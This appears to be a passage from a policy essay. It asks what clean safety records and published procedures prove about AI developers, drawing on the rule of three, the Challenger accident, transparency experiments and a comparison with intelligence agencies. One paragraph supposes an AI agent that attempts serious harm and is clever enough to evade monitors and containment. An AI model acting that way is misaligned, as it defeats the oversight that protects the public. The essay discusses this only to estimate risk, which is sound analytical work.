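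Audits can change behaviour and not just paperwork, but Olken knew this only because he measured the roads as well as the accounts. Power's worry still partly holds, because officials in the audited villages gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors were less likely to catch. For an AI developer, the equivalent of measuring the roads would be attacking its safeguards or planting flaws for its reviewers to find.

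### What 300 safe decisions prove

Suppose a company has made 300 comparable decisions to release or use a model, and none has led to a disaster. If each decision carries the same unknown probability *p* of disaster, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^300. To find the highest *p* that the record doesn't make implausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01.

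Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After *n* trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/300, or 1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the record can't rule out 1%. At that rate, the company would have a 95% chance of at least one disaster in its next 300 decisions.

A failure rate below 1% would be excellent for many products. For an accident that could kill thousands of people, one might want a rate below 1 in 10,000. Establishing that would take about 30,000 decisions without a failure, or 3,000 years at ten major decisions a year.

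The space shuttle shows how a clean record can mislead. It flew 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. That record was compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, found that NASA's managers estimated the rate at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers estimated it at closer to 1 in 100. By the end of the program, two of 135 flights had ended in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later concluded that the managers had followed the agency's rules when they decided to launch *Challenger*.

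AI developers have a harder problem than NASA did, because their past decisions soon stop being comparable to new ones. The shuttles kept the same basic design for 30 years, while a developer may replace its best model within months, and the new model may have abilities the old one lacked. Three hundred safe releases of models that could not break a cipher are almost no evidence that it is safe to release one that can. A developer could reach 300 sooner by counting every minor update, but it would be adding decisions that carried hardly any risk. Weeks of safe public use reassured METR about Claude Opus 4.6, but that kind of evidence has to be gathered again for each new model.

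The rule also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If thieves copied a model and nobody found out, the release would count as a success.

Near misses help estimate the risk of disaster because they are more common than disasters. Suppose an AI agent attempts something seriously harmful in 1 of every 1,000 long projects, monitors miss 15% of those attempts, and the computer system fails to contain 1% of the attempts they miss. Multiplying these rates gives about 1.5 disasters per million projects, a rate no company could have established by counting disasters. But the multiplication assumes that the failures are independent. If a model attempting harm is clever enough to evade the monitors and the containment, the rate could be as high as 1 in 1,000.

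The same arithmetic partly supports Brand. A programme that thwarts a plot every two or three years on average could still go seven years without thwarting one. But the board had also looked at how investigators used the records and found that they could usually have got the same information another way, which strengthened the majority's case.

### Does openness make people more trusting?

Organisations often publish their procedures to win trust. Jenny de Fine Licht, a Swedish political scientist, and three colleagues tested whether this works in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014). Participants read short invented accounts of representatives making a decision at a school. In some versions, the representatives met behind closed doors, with or without carefully justifying the decision afterwards. In others, participants could see how the representatives reached the decision.

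People accepted the procedure more readily when the representatives gave careful reasons after a closed meeting. Letting people see the whole process increased acceptance more than this only when the representatives behaved almost ideally, listening to each other and debating the merits. This is convenient for a company with secrets, which can apparently win much of the available goodwill by giving good explanations afterward.

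De Fine Licht's other experiments make the effect look less dependable. In a 2011 study of how a public health service sets priorities, more openness tended to lower people's trust in health care, perhaps because it reminded them that some patients have to go without treatment. In a later experiment with about a thousand participants, openness helped less for decisions that trade off people's lives and health than for decisions in areas such as culture and leisure. Decisions about dangerous AI seem closer to the first kind, so people might trust an honest developer less after it publishes its procedures.

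These results don't show whether the decision-makers deserved more trust. In the school experiment, participants' acceptance changed because they had read a different account, and there were no real representatives whose honesty could differ. People can even accept a reason that gives no information. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues, someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the job was small, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", almost as many as when the person claimed to be in a rush. When the job was large, the empty reason made no difference.

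A published explanation is evidence of trustworthiness only if trustworthy organisations are more likely than untrustworthy ones to produce it. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company is trustworthy. If 80% of trustworthy companies and 80% of untrustworthy ones can publish a polished account of their procedures, reading one should leave that estimate unchanged. If 80% of trustworthy companies but only 20% of untrustworthy ones would let a reviewer open files at random and publish the results, learning that a company had done so should raise the estimate to 80%. A survey might well find that public trust rose by the same amount in both cases.

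### How AI companies differ from agencies

Most of the evidence about process transparency comes from intelligence agencies. In the table, "weaker" means the same published procedures give less assurance about an AI developer than about an agency.

| | Intelligence agency | AI developer | Effect for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | The law defines its task and limits | It may do whatever no law forbids, and it writes most of its own rules | Weaker |
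| Profit and competition | No shareholders, and no domestic rival ready to replace it | A careful company can lose business to a careless one | Weaker |
| Who bears the harm | People who seldom find out | Users, who often notice; in a disaster, everyone | Stronger for everyday harm, weaker for disasters |
| Speed of change | Section 702 kept its basic form from 2008 to 2026 | New models every few months | Weaker |
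| Staff duties | An oath, a security clearance and prison for leaking | A contract and often shares in the company | Somewhat stronger |
| Government's role | The government oversees itself | The overseer is also a customer | Weaker |

The lack of an outside mandate matters because compliance is more informative when someone else wrote the rules. When the FBI follows its search procedures, it is respecting limits that Congress and a court imposed. A developer that follows its safety framework is keeping a promise it chose to make and can usually revise. The developer does have one advantage over the FBI, since it can publish most of its own secrets without asking a classification office.

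Competition puts pressure on those promises, as Anthropic acknowledged when it gave up some of its own in February 2026. The NSA has foreign rivals, but it doesn't lose its budget to a foreign service with laxer rules. Outsiders can compare AI developers with each other, which is hard to do with an agency that has no domestic equivalent. Such comparisons help with disclosure but probably don't make up for the pressure to release early.

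People rarely learn that an FBI agent has improperly read their messages, so the public has to rely almost entirely on published procedures and what reviewers report. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, by contrast, the user may notice, complain or sue, and researchers can test the model themselves, so outsiders can check results as well as procedure. They can't do this for models that a company uses only internally, and such checks come too late to prevent a catastrophe. The people harmed might live in countries with no say over the company.

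Fast change quickly makes any record of good behaviour outdated, for the same reason that undermines the count of 300 decisions. It also leaves reviewers less time to learn how a system works. The surveillance court took three years to discover what the NSA was collecting from internet cables, long enough for several generations of AI models. But fast change also lets a developer publish its old secrets sooner than an agency can.

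Employees' silence about falsified records is somewhat more reassuring at an AI developer than at an intelligence agency, because AI researchers risk less by speaking out than intelligence officers do. This is the only point on which AI developers look better, and the advantage is partly offset because researchers have no duty to the public comparable to the officers' oath to support the Constitution, and their shares in the company give them a reason to want the next release to succeed.

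Governments have a conflict of interest in overseeing both surveillance and AI. A president who relies on surveillance for the daily briefing also appoints the officials who supervise it. The US government uses AI developers' models, and the NSA reportedly wants a first look at their discoveries in cryptography, so officials who found a useful model unsafe might have to give it up. As a large customer, the government can demand access that an ordinary regulator lacks, but it may use that access to get a better product. For surveillance, the government at least needed a court's approval every year. For AI, the closest thing to an overseer without this conflict is a government that depends less on the models for its own security, such as California's or the European Union's.
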